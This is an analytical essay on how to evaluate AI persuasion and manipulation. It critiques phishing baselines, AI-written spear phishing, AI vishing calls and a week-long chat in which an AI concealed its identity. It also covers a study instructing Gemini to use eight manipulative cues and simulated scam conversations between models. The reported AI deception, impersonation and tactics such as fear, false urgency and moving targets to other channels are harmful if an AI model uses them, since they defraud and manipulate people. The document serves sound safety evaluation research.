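If an evaluator writes one test for each tactic, they can't separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of the story. An agent might appear harmless when it uses authority because the test has it pose as a tax official to someone who has already paid, but the same agent might succeed by posing as a supplier to someone who is expecting an invoice. Ranking tactics by danger from six such tests would repeat the mistake of comparing nine phishing emails, each with a different story.

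A fairer comparison varies the tactic while keeping the story the same, then repeats this with a second story, and with both people whose work the story fits well and people whose work it fits badly. With Cialdini's six principles, a version that uses none of them, two stories and two levels of fit, the evaluator needs 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 tests instead of 6. This is a minimum, because two stories are too few to represent all the situations where someone might use a tactic.

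Evaluators who can't run 28 tests should at least record the story, how well it fits the person's work, whether the person knows the supposed sender and whether the person is under time pressure. They should also keep authority among the tactics they test, because it worked well in other studies despite its poor result with students in 2014.

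## What phishing success rates say about AI

To judge whether an AI agent is dangerously persuasive, an evaluator needs to know how well people do at the same task. Companies have sent their staff millions of simulated phishing emails, and the results seem to provide a human baseline. The average phishing susceptibility rate in Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis was 21%. If an agent talked 30% of participants into revealing a secret code, it might therefore seem better at social engineering than a typical human attacker.

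An attacker's skill is only one of the factors that determine a phishing success rate, so judging an AI model's skill from the rate alone would be a mistake. Experiments in which AI models wrote the emails, made the phone calls or ran the chats show how much the other factors matter.

### AI-personalised emails at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, report the largest field experiment on personalised AI phishing so far. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university, including researchers, office staff and technicians. Of those who received a generic email, 3.9% clicked the link. The rate was 10.0% for emails that AI models had tailored to the recipient and 24.2% for emails that a person had tailored. The AI-personalised emails cost about $0.03 each.

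An employee's chance of getting each kind of email depended on whether Czybik and colleagues found public information about them online. They found none for 3,731 employees, who could therefore only receive generic emails. Of the other 4,010, they randomly chose 100 to receive an email from a human writer and 600 to receive a generic one, and sent AI-personalised emails to the remaining 3,310. About half of the generic emails were a password-reset notice written by people, and the rest were a survey invitation written by AI.

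| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information found | Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Public information found | Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Public information found | Generic | 547 | 32 (5.9%) |
| No public information found | Generic | 3,106 | 112 (3.6%) |

(The published 10.0% divides the 330 clicks by the number of emails sent. Dividing by the number delivered, as for the other emails, gives 10.4%.)

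Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, and give a ratio of 2.74. But that ratio compares all personalised emails, including the human-written ones, with all generic emails. Without the human-written ones, it falls to about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4, which matches a comparison with the password-reset notice alone.

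All three ratios are probably too high, because about 85% of the people who received a generic email had no public information online, and they clicked less often than the other recipients of those emails. More of the emails to them also failed to arrive, so some of their accounts may have been inactive. The fairest comparison uses only people with public information, whom the researchers assigned at random. Among them, people clicked on AI-personalised emails about 1.8 times as often as on generic ones (10.4 ÷ 5.9), with a 95% interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.5.

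Even this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The AI-personalised emails were mostly about academic matters, such as conferences and research collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. The password notice also resembled emails from the university's earlier phishing exercises, so some employees may have recognised it.

More information about the target did not make the AI emails more effective. Among the third of people with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on an AI-personalised email, compared with 5.5% who clicked on a generic one. Among those with the shortest profiles, the figures were 12.7% and 5.5%. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and reused fewer specific details, which may have made the emails less convincing.

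### The human writer and the models

The 24.2% for human-written emails comes from one writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent seven minutes on each email and used the same kind of public information as the AI. With 99 recipients, the true rate for this writer could be between about 17% and 34%. Another expert might have done much better or worse.

The AI side of the comparison is also narrow. Czybik and colleagues used small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that they could run on their own hardware, and these were far behind the best available models by the time the paper appeared in August 2026. The researchers also warned all employees that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete suspicious emails. For both reasons, they regard 10.0% as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

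The paper treats the human writer's 24.2% success rate as an upper bound for more advanced models. Nothing in the experiment supports this, since the results of a person who had seven minutes per email don't limit what a model can do.

An AI can be as dangerous as a human expert even if its phishing emails have a lower success rate. The human writer needed almost 12 hours to get 24 clicks, or about one every half hour. The AI emails cost about $0.30 per click, and an attacker could send them to every employee with a public profile. Persuading fewer people per attempt than an expert is therefore not enough reason for an evaluator to clear a model.

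### Why other studies found different rates

Other studies of AI-written phishing report very different results. The figures for the first three studies in this table come from Czybik and colleagues' review of earlier research.

| Study | Recipients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First study by Heiding and colleagues (2023) | 112 people | AI up to 44%, people up to 79% |
| Bethany and colleagues (2025) | 9,129 people at a university | AI about as effective as people |
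| Weinz and colleagues (2025) | 36,699 people at several organisations | AI above 30% in some companies |
| Second study by Heiding and colleagues (2026) | 101 volunteers | AI 54%, people 54% |
| Brigham Young University (2026) | Not reported | AI 28%, people 21% |
| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | 7,741 employees | Personalised: AI 10.0%, a person 24.2% |

In their second study, reported in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers around universities and offered them a $5 gift card. The volunteers knew they would receive "targeted marketing emails" but not that these would be phishing. People who sign up for marketing emails have a reason to open them and may think that the researchers want them to click. In the control group, 12% clicked on ordinary spam that had been lightly edited to get past filters.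 That is a higher click rate than AI-personalised emails achieved in Germany, where employees expected phishing. Comparing the two rates directly would misleadingly suggest that ordinary spam is more persuasive than personalised AI phishing.

Heiding and colleagues' finding that AI matched human experts is more informative, because all four groups took part in the same experiment. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between AI and experts could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The AI also had more information about each recipient, and wrote each email around that person's own projects and interests, while the experts wrote about the recipient's general field.

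The first study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared GPT-4 with people who followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for writing convincing phishing emails. Between the two studies, the best result for AI without human help rose from 44% to 54%, while the result for people using these rules fell from 79% to 54%. The human method is unlikely to have become so much worse. The volunteers and the emails changed, which could easily account for the AI's 10-point gain too.

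The Brigham Young figures may not be click rates. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for successful human-written ones. KSL doesn't give the number of participants or explain how the researchers decided that someone had been fooled. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot by the same group, in which willing participants ranked text messages written for them. If the new study worked similarly, its 28% reflects people's judgments about messages they knew were part of a study.

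People's judgments of simulated phishing can be useful. Because participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew the phishing was simulated, the researchers could show each of them several messages and ask which workplace details seemed believable or suspicious. But the paper warns that this design can't estimate how often real phishing would succeed.

### AI phone calls

A phone call is closer to what a persuasive agent does, because the target can ask questions and hesitate. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 240 paid participants played a secretary at an invented company. Each received three calls from an AI system based on GPT-4, without knowing that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless. In the third, the caller used a false identity to ask for a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct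 phone number, all fictitious. Of the participants, 52% gave the caller the information.

That average conceals large differences between four groups of 60, which received increasingly strong warnings:

| What participants had been told | Share who disclosed |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 38% |
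| Phone attackers have already targeted the company | 33% |

The system and the type of request stayed the same, but the success rate ranged from 33% to 77% depending on the instructions participants received. All four rates exceed the 21% average for phishing emails, by margins ranging from 12 percentage points with the strongest warning to 56 with none. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether a person would have done better than the AI under any of these instructions.

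Participants were protecting made-up information for a made-up company, so they had less to lose than a real secretary would. But an employee may feel more pressure to help a real chief executive's business partner than a participant feels in a 15-minute study.

Of the 116 participants who disclosed nothing useful, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, and the system then hung up. A more persistent agent could have sent the email or called again, so the measured success rate depends partly on when the agent gives up.

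There is less evidence on synthetic voices themselves. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports what people thought of the voices in recorded openings of scam calls. The recordings stopped before the caller asked for anything, so the study can't give a compliance rate.

### A week of chat

In romance scams, criminals may spend weeks building trust before they mention money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that imitated this stage. Twenty-two volunteers chatted by text with two partners for seven days, believing they were in a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that hid what it was. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the person.

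These percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is between 3% and 18%, depending on how many people complied with both requests. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, so the AI's offer may have been better. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study.

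The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat, so this human baseline is probably too low. Interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations suggest that the experiment covered only part of the crime. Junior workers make contact and build trust, and then senior workers take over to get the money.

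A person outperformed AI by more than two to one in the German email experiment, while AI outperformed people by a similar margin in these chats. Chat may suit AI better than email does, but the chat agent also used much stronger models, and the people it was compared with were less expert. No experiment has yet tested the same AI and the same people in both settings, so nobody knows how much each difference matters.

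### What a click measures

For a phishing attack to succeed, the email has to arrive, the recipient has to open it and click on the link, and in many attacks they must then enter a password. Studies often report only how many people clicked. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) describes data from the security company Fortra on 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. Of these, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, so almost two-thirds of those who clicked did not submit one.

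An evaluator can't use this proportion to estimate stolen passwords from clicks elsewhere, because the number of people who click out of curiosity and stop at the login page depends on the email and the page. The German employees who clicked weren't all deceived either. Fewer than 20 people answered the relevant survey questions after clicking on an AI-personalised email, but on average they leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. They answered after learning that the email was a test, so some may have said this to save face.

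Reports to security staff also matter. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that looked at passwords and reports as well as clicks. The analysis appears to be *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) by Pistachio, a company that provides phishing simulations. Of the 123,692 users in that report, 1.57% gave away login details on their first simulated attack, and more people reported the email than clicked on it.

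The same programme can also improve on one measure and worsen on another. In *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, Pogorelec (2026) summarises results from Pistachio in which clicks fell by 27% and leaked credentials by 41% between the sixth and twelfth months, but reports also fell, by 19%. Clicks had risen in the first six months, while the tests became harder and more frequent. The groups at each stage overlapped but were not identical, so these changes don't show how particular people learned.

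When an employee reports a phishing email, security staff can remove it from other inboxes, which protects people who would have fallen for it. If an attacker emails 100 employees and the third one reports it, the other 97 may never see the message. An experiment in which an agent talks to each participant separately leaves out this protection, so its results could overstate the danger to an organisation.

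### Filtered, unread and legitimate mail

Researchers usually arrange for their phishing emails to get past the spam filter, since they want to test people, not software. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026), did this at a Norwegian hospital after the filter flagged their email in a trial run. In the largest group, 396 of 753 staff (53%) clicked. If the filter had kept blocking the email, almost nobody would have seen it. The 53% therefore measures how staff respond to an email that reaches them, and greatly overstates how often the attack would work at that hospital.

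Filters won't necessarily stop AI-personalised emails, however. When Czybik and colleagues exposed 3,949 of their emails to the university's filter, it flagged one.

Unread emails lower the measured rate, just as blocked ones do. This matters when comparing an email with a conversation, because someone chatting with an agent has usually read what it wrote. Some security programs also distort the count by opening links automatically. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analysed 68,743 simulated phishing emails from a company that tested, before each campaign, whether its emails arrived and whether the recorded clicks came from people. The company also recorded separately whether recipients opened an email, clicked a link or submitted data.

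People are supposed to click on links in genuine emails, so a phishing click rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison group that receives genuine emails of the same kind. Neither Czybik and colleagues nor Heiding and colleagues included one. Suppose 10% of researchers click on a fake conference invitation. If 9% click on a real one, the fake is convincing but hasn't changed people's behavior much. If only 1% click on a real one, the fake has some persuasive power that real invitations lack. A test of an AI agent has the same problem unless some participants receive the request from an honest agent.

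### Trained and repeatedly tested recipients

Differences in training probably don't explain much of the variation between studies, because the best evidence suggests that ordinary training has little effect. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw one of four kinds of training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%.

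One reason is that few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish the training may already be more careful.

The choice of email mattered far more. Some of the ten emails fooled 1% to 2% of employees, and others more than 30%. Almost any agent would look impressive if the human baseline were one of the weak emails, but the same agent might look unremarkable against a strong one.

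Braun and colleagues rated 96 phishing campaigns at 36 organisations with the NIST Phish Scale, and the rated difficulty did not significantly predict how many people did something dangerous. This suggests that evaluators can't easily adjust success rates for the difficulty of the emails. Rates also varied widely between organisations, so a result from one or two employers may not hold at others.

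Phishing success rates also depend on how many attempts are counted. In the median simulation at UC San Diego Health, 10% of employees clicked, but more than 56% clicked at least once over the whole study. The 10% figure is the better guide to a single attempt, and the 56% figure to an attacker who keeps trying. Pogorelec notes that when companies reuse the same templates, employees may learn to recognise the exercises without getting better at spotting new attacks. The same could happen in a long series of tests on an AI agent if the evaluator keeps using the same participants.

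### Using phishing results in tests of AI agents

An evaluator who wants a human baseline has to test human attackers in the same experiment as the agent, with the same goal, the same information about the target, and targets drawn at random from the same group. If the agent gets the secret code from 30% of participants and human callers get it from 15%, the agent is twice as successful under those conditions. If the human callers get it from 60%, the agent is half as successful. The 21% average for phishing emails doesn't help the evaluator determine which case is true.

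Evaluators need to choose the human attackers as carefully as they choose the model. Czybik and colleagues' single expert and the briefly trained staff in the chat experiment are very different baselines. Several attackers of known experience would make a better baseline, because evaluators could then see how much the result depends on the individual attacker.

Comparisons within one study are more likely to apply elsewhere, especially when the researchers assigned people at random. In Germany, personalised emails got more clicks than generic ones, which is a reason to test agents both with and without information about the target. The size of the effect is less dependable, since the same AI emails had a clear advantage with people who had little information online and almost none with those who had a lot.

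One-way phishing emails provide the least evidence about what happens after a target hesitates, because the writer gets no chance to respond. A model that writes excellent phishing emails could still be a poor caller if it contradicts itself under questioning, and patient answers could make a mediocre email writer effective on calls. To test this, the evaluator needs to let people question the agent and record whether they refuse, delay, check its story with someone else or report it.

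## Whether counting manipulative cues predicts an AI's effect on people

If the number of manipulative cues in an AI's replies predicted how strongly it influences people, evaluators could count cues in every new model and recruit participants only occasionally. The best evidence on this is the Google DeepMind study that introduced propensity and efficacy. In that study, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both for the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. When they told the model to manipulate people in conversations about public policy, the share of its replies that contained a cue more than tripled, but there was no clear difference in what people believed or did.

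### The nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran one experiment on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

- Under explicit steering, the model had instructions to argue for one option and to use manipulative cues.
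- Under non-explicit steering, the model had the same goal, but its instructions did not mention manipulation.
- In the comparison group, people never talked to an AI and instead turned over cards that favoured one option.

People in the first two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. In the policy experiments, they discussed a national issue such as high-speed rail in the UK or farm subsidies in India. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between two fictional funds, one stable and one riskier. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

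Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started out neutral or on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80, and as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. These yes-or-no measures don't record how far people moved, so a shift from 51 to 49 can count as a flip when a shift from 95 to 55 doesn't.

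Each experiment also measured two behaviours, one that was free and one that cost participants a little money. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 or £3 bonus (₹180 in India). In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra $1 or £1 on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the charities and investments were not real.

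The finance measures are weaker evidence of influence than they look, because people could stake the bonus on whatever division of the money they had chosen, even if they had ignored the model's advice. A higher rate of staking it might mean only that talking things over made people more confident in their choice.

### The eight cues

The researchers took the cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' map of mechanisms:

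- **Appeals to guilt** make someone feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting.
- **Appeals to fear** exaggerate a real danger or invent one.
- **Othering and maligning** divides people into "us" and "them" and attributes bad qualities to "them", which includes scapegoating.
- **Doubt in the environment** makes someone distrust information from the people around them or from institutions such as the news media.
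- **Doubt in perception** makes someone question their own judgment, abilities or memory.
- **False promises** offer a reward that the AI cannot guarantee and that is very unlikely to arrive.
- **Social conformity pressure** pushes someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society.
- **False urgency or scarcity** hurries someone by stressing a short deadline or a limited supply.

Experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped select these eight cues as the most important signs of a threat to a person's ability to decide for themselves. That is a reasonable way to look for process harm. But nobody selected the cues for how well they work, so there was no strong reason to expect the total number of cues to predict an AI's influence.

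Some of the definitions also cover honest argument. An AI that correctly points out a newspaper's error raises doubts about information from an institution, which on a plain reading counts as "doubt in the environment". A language model counted the cues, and only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its quality only on that topic.

### More cues, similar outcomes

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If each reply had an independent chance of containing a cue, a conversation with five replies would include at least one cue 84% of the time under explicit steering (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% of the time under non-explicit steering (1 − 0.912⁵), which is a smaller relative difference. The non-explicit group was therefore also exposed to manipulation, so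 the comparison is between higher and lower levels of exposure.

Akbulut and colleagues reported efficacy as odds ratios that compare each AI group with the people who read cards. In the finance experiments, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 316 people and failed to strengthen those of 328, which gives odds of 0.96 (316 ÷ 328). The cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 people and failed to strengthen those of 489, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio, calculated from the unrounded odds, is 4.76. However, the AI was only about 2.9 times as likely as the cards to strengthen a belief, because the shares of people whose beliefs strengthened were 49% and 17%.

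Each cell in this table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, then the one for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks ratios whose 95% interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
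| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

(The paper notes a data error that the researchers corrected. The finance and health ratios agree with the participant counts in its appendix.)

For public policy, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between explicit and non-explicit steering. About 40% of people signed the petition under explicit steering and 39% under non-explicit steering, and just under 15% donated in each group. An evaluator with only the cue counts would have expected a much larger gap.

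But the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect. The 95% interval for the difference in petition signing runs from about 2 percentage points lower under explicit steering to 5 or 6 points higher. Without any instruction to manipulate, the model's advantage over the cards was about 5 points. The results are therefore consistent with the extra cues adding nothing or doubling that advantage.

The direction of the results suggests a small effect. Explicit steering did at least as well as non-explicit steering on all 12 measures across the three topics, and significantly better on three of them (strengthened beliefs in finance and both measures of belief in health). The 12 measures are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be, because the same people contributed to several of them.

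The largest of these gaps was in health, where 55% of the people who started out opposed changed sides under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. Manipulation may explain the gap, but participants also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to its instructions and made it dull to talk to. Longer instructions with a list of tactics might have given it more to say. Without cue counts for the health conversations, we can't tell which explanation is right.

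Extra cues might leave the outcomes in the policy conversations unchanged because the cues don't work, or because some work while others backfire. The instruction to manipulate might also have displaced useful content. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, facts and evidence changed political opinions more than any other strategy, so a model that fills its replies with appeals to guilt and fear could lose about as much persuasiveness as it gains.

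People did not seem to notice much difference between the two versions. They rated the explicitly steered model only slightly lower for giving a balanced view of the policy (3.5 versus 3.7 out of 5). This matters for process harm because people who don't notice manipulation have little chance to guard against it.

### The same pattern between models

Evaluators usually want to compare models rather than instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison of this kind, which used a test with 610 participants in the UK and a separate set of simulated conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when its instructions encouraged manipulation and when they only asked it to help the user decide. Both models influenced people more than cards did on most measures, but the two models'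 influence did not differ significantly.

The test was too small to show that the two models were equally persuasive. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to an AI. If half of them talked to each model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Still, someone who ranked the models by cue counts would have called the newer one more dangerous, and the participants' results did not support that.

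Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is close to its risk threshold for harmful manipulation, because the threshold is about how far a model can change beliefs and behaviour. In its next published result, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company reports efficacy but gives no cue counts. The largest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the level that would trigger an alert.

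A single maximum is hard to interpret, however. In the March 2026 study, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio was 4.76 in finance but 2.10 in public policy, so a developer could get an alarming or a reassuring figure for the same model depending on the topic tested.

### Fear, guilt and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues correlated with particular outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue correlated significantly with either measure of behaviour.

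King (2026) wrote in DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" but that this needed more research. The caution is justified because the researchers didn't randomly assign cues to people. The model chose its words in response to what each person said, which can produce a misleading correlation between cues and outcomes.

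Suppose 100 participants are stubborn and 100 are open-minded, and that 10% of the stubborn ones and 50% of the open-minded ones change their minds whatever the model does. The model appeals to fear with 60 of the stubborn people, because they keep disagreeing, and with 20 of the open-minded ones. Of the 80 people who received these appeals, 16 change their minds (6 + 10), or 20%. Of the other 120, 44 do (4 + 40), or 37%. Fear has no effect in this example, but it appears to backfire because the model used it mostly on stubborn people.

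The positive correlations could also be misleading because cues depend on the subject too. One of the American policies was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for this would naturally question whether people can trust them, which would count as the cue "doubt in the environment". If people were also easier to persuade on that policy than on high-speed rail, the cue would correlate with changed beliefs even if it persuaded nobody.

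The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests they ran. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests, though they ran fewer because they left out cues with too few cases. At the usual 5% level, one or two of 32 tests would look significant by chance. Mistakes by the AI judge, on the other hand, would tend to hide real connections. The correlations are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but they don't justify dropping fear cues from a test or telling a developer that guilt cues are harmless.

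### Differences between topics and countries

The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results for one topic may not hold for another, and that evaluators should test a model in the high-stakes areas where people will use it.

Part of this pattern comes from the cards. Among people who started out neutral or on the favoured side, the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% in finance, compared with 47% in public policy and 58% in health. Under explicit steering, the model strengthened beliefs in 49%, 56% and 59% of cases, respectively. By this measure, the model succeeded most often in health, where its advantage over the cards was smallest. An odds ratio close to 1 in health means that the model did no better than very effective cards,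 not that it had no influence.

Differences in how the cards were presented may explain some of this. They looked like user reviews in the health experiments, analysts' opinions in the finance experiments, and summaries of search results in the policy experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the reviews may have been more appealing. But weak cards don't fully explain the finance result, since explicit steering also flipped more beliefs in finance (65%) than in health (55%) or public policy (49%).

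A strong result in finance also doesn't necessarily mean that manipulation worked. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people who could ask questions may have understood the technical details better than people who read cards, in which case part of the effect was closer to rational persuasion.

The differences between countries are also easy to misread. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or give up money, even though the conversations and cards strengthened fewer of their beliefs.

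However, these comparisons pooled all three conditions, including the people who only read cards, so they show that Indian participants agreed to more requests overall. Testing whether the AI had a larger effect in India would require comparing its advantage over the cards in each country. If 50% of people in one country sign a petition after talking to the AI and 45% sign after reading cards, while the figures in another country are 30% and 20%, the first country has the higher signing rate but the AI has the larger effect in the second. The study shows that British results are an unreliable guide to how often people in India will comply, but not that the model manipulates people in India more successfully.

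### What each view can claim

The study gives the most support to evaluators who want to measure what people do. Anyone who counted cues instead would have expected explicit steering to be far more effective in the policy conversations, and would have been wrong or at least badly overconfident. But the results also show how much a measured effect depends on the comparison group. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the highest odds ratio in the study might have been unremarkable.

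Counting manipulative cues can also show differences between models that outcomes don't. In the policy conversations, the two versions of the model were about equally dangerous judged by outcomes alone, but one used manipulative cues in more than three times as many of its replies. A developer that cares about people's ability to make their own decisions has a reason to fix that version even if it persuades no more people than the other.

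A total count of manipulative cues can hide the effects of individual tactics. If maligning a group makes people more likely to change their minds and fear makes them less likely, a model that uses both could have a high propensity and no extra influence. That would be a reason to report each cue separately, but the only evidence here that individual tactics differ comes from correlations, which can't show what caused what.

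Evaluators who describe the whole attack can point to the differences between topics. The same model with similar instructions did much better than the cards in finance but hardly better in health, so "Gemini 3 Pro under explicit steering" isn't enough to describe a test. But the topics also differed in their cards and in what people could do at the end, so the study can't show which part of the situation mattered. It also left out much of what these evaluators want to vary. The model was always an adviser in a single text conversation and didn't need to impersonate anyone, use tools or remember earlier conversations. King said that DeepMind planned to study audio, video, images and agents' abilities next.

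### Assigning tactics at random

An experiment that assigned the tactics at random could settle much of this. Before each conversation, the researchers would randomly decide whether to instruct the model to use fear, regardless of what the person later said. Stubborn and open-minded people would then be equally likely to get a model with that instruction, so a difference in outcomes would be due to the instruction. The researchers would have to group people by the instruction the model received, not by the cues it used, because the model might follow the instruction more readily with some people than with others.

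In every version, the model should also have the same facts to draw on and write replies of similar length. Otherwise, an instruction to use fear might also lead the model to give fewer facts, and the experiment would measure the combined effect of both changes. DeepMind has published the materials for its studies, so another team could reuse its policies, cards and measures of behaviour.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the study design. If 40% of people sign a petition without a given cue and 45% sign with it, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 1,530 people per group. Testing the eight cues separately, plus a group with none, would require about 13,800 people for a single topic.

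A design that needs fewer participants is to include or leave out each of the eight cues independently, as Wright and colleagues did with Cialdini's six principles in their phishing emails. Every participant's response would provide evidence about all eight cues. Half of the participants would see each cue, and about 3,060 people would be enough to detect an effect of that size for any single cue. Correcting for testing eight cues at once would require more people. The model would use four cues with the average participant, which might make the conversations strange, and a tactic might work differently alone than alongside several others.

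Random assignment has a drawback too, because it measures how well a tactic works on people in general, whereas a skilled agent would appeal to guilt only with people who seem likely to feel guilty. The experiment should therefore include another group in which the model can choose freely among the same cues. If more people were persuaded in that group than in any group with a fixed set of cues, the danger would lie partly in how well the model chooses, which a count of its cues would not measure.

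## Whether simulated targets and automated judges can replace people

A taxonomy can produce far more tests than an evaluator can run on people. Trying each of 480 combinations of strategy, scenario, medium and goal on 100 people would take 48,000 participants for every new model. Many evaluators therefore have one language model play the target and another judge the transcripts. This lets them run thousands of conversations, but the results are useful only if the simulated target reacts roughly as a person would and the judge can recognise what the agent did.

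### How a simulated test runs

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,648 simulated scam conversations in English and Chinese. In each one, a model playing a scammer attempted one of ten common types of fraud on another model playing an ordinary user. Eight models took both roles and were paired with each other and with themselves. A conversation ended when the scam succeeded, the target recognised it, the exchange broke down, or ten turns had passed. The scammer model then reported the outcome, and two people checked its report against the transcript and corrected any mistakes.

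The scams succeeded in only 4.1% to 5.4% of conversations, depending on the language. The target recognised the scam in 33% to 38% of conversations, and 30% to 41% ran out of turns. The rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, broke down, mostly because a model's safety rules stopped it from continuing. These breakdowns lower the success rate even though the target didn't resist the scam. Excluding them would raise the 5.4% success rate to about 7%.

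Yuan and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as estimates of how well real scams work. The simulated target was a single generic user in a potentially suspicious situation, and it reasoned about warning signs before replying. Real victims seldom start out so alert. They also had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused from the first turn to play a scammer, so the simulation can't measure how persuasive those models would be if someone bypassed their refusals.

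The transcripts are more informative than the success rates. Urgency appeared in 78% of the English attacks and 51% of the Chinese ones, and in both languages more than 80% of attackers tried to move the conversation to another channel. A list of psychological tactics alone would have no category for this. Targets often responded to urgency by delaying and to claims of authority by trying to verify them.

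*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some people are easier to deceive by prompting simulated targets with personalities based on the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. The researchers ran 900 conversations in which a model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency to get confidential information. They ran another 450 in which the model had the same role but no malicious goal, a non-malicious comparison that most phishing studies lack. They scored each attack on three levels, so winning the target's trust without getting any information counted as partial success.

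Attacks often succeeded against agreeable targets, and against conscientious ones when the attacker seemed official. Kumarage and colleagues point out that this matches research on people and suggest that the simulation captures real vulnerabilities. But the target model was following a written description of each trait, and its training data probably included much of the same psychology research. The comparison was also a weak test. Kumarage and colleagues cite earlier studies that link *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing, but match their own finding about *high* conscientiousness to research on obedience to rules, so some human research would have agreed with either result.

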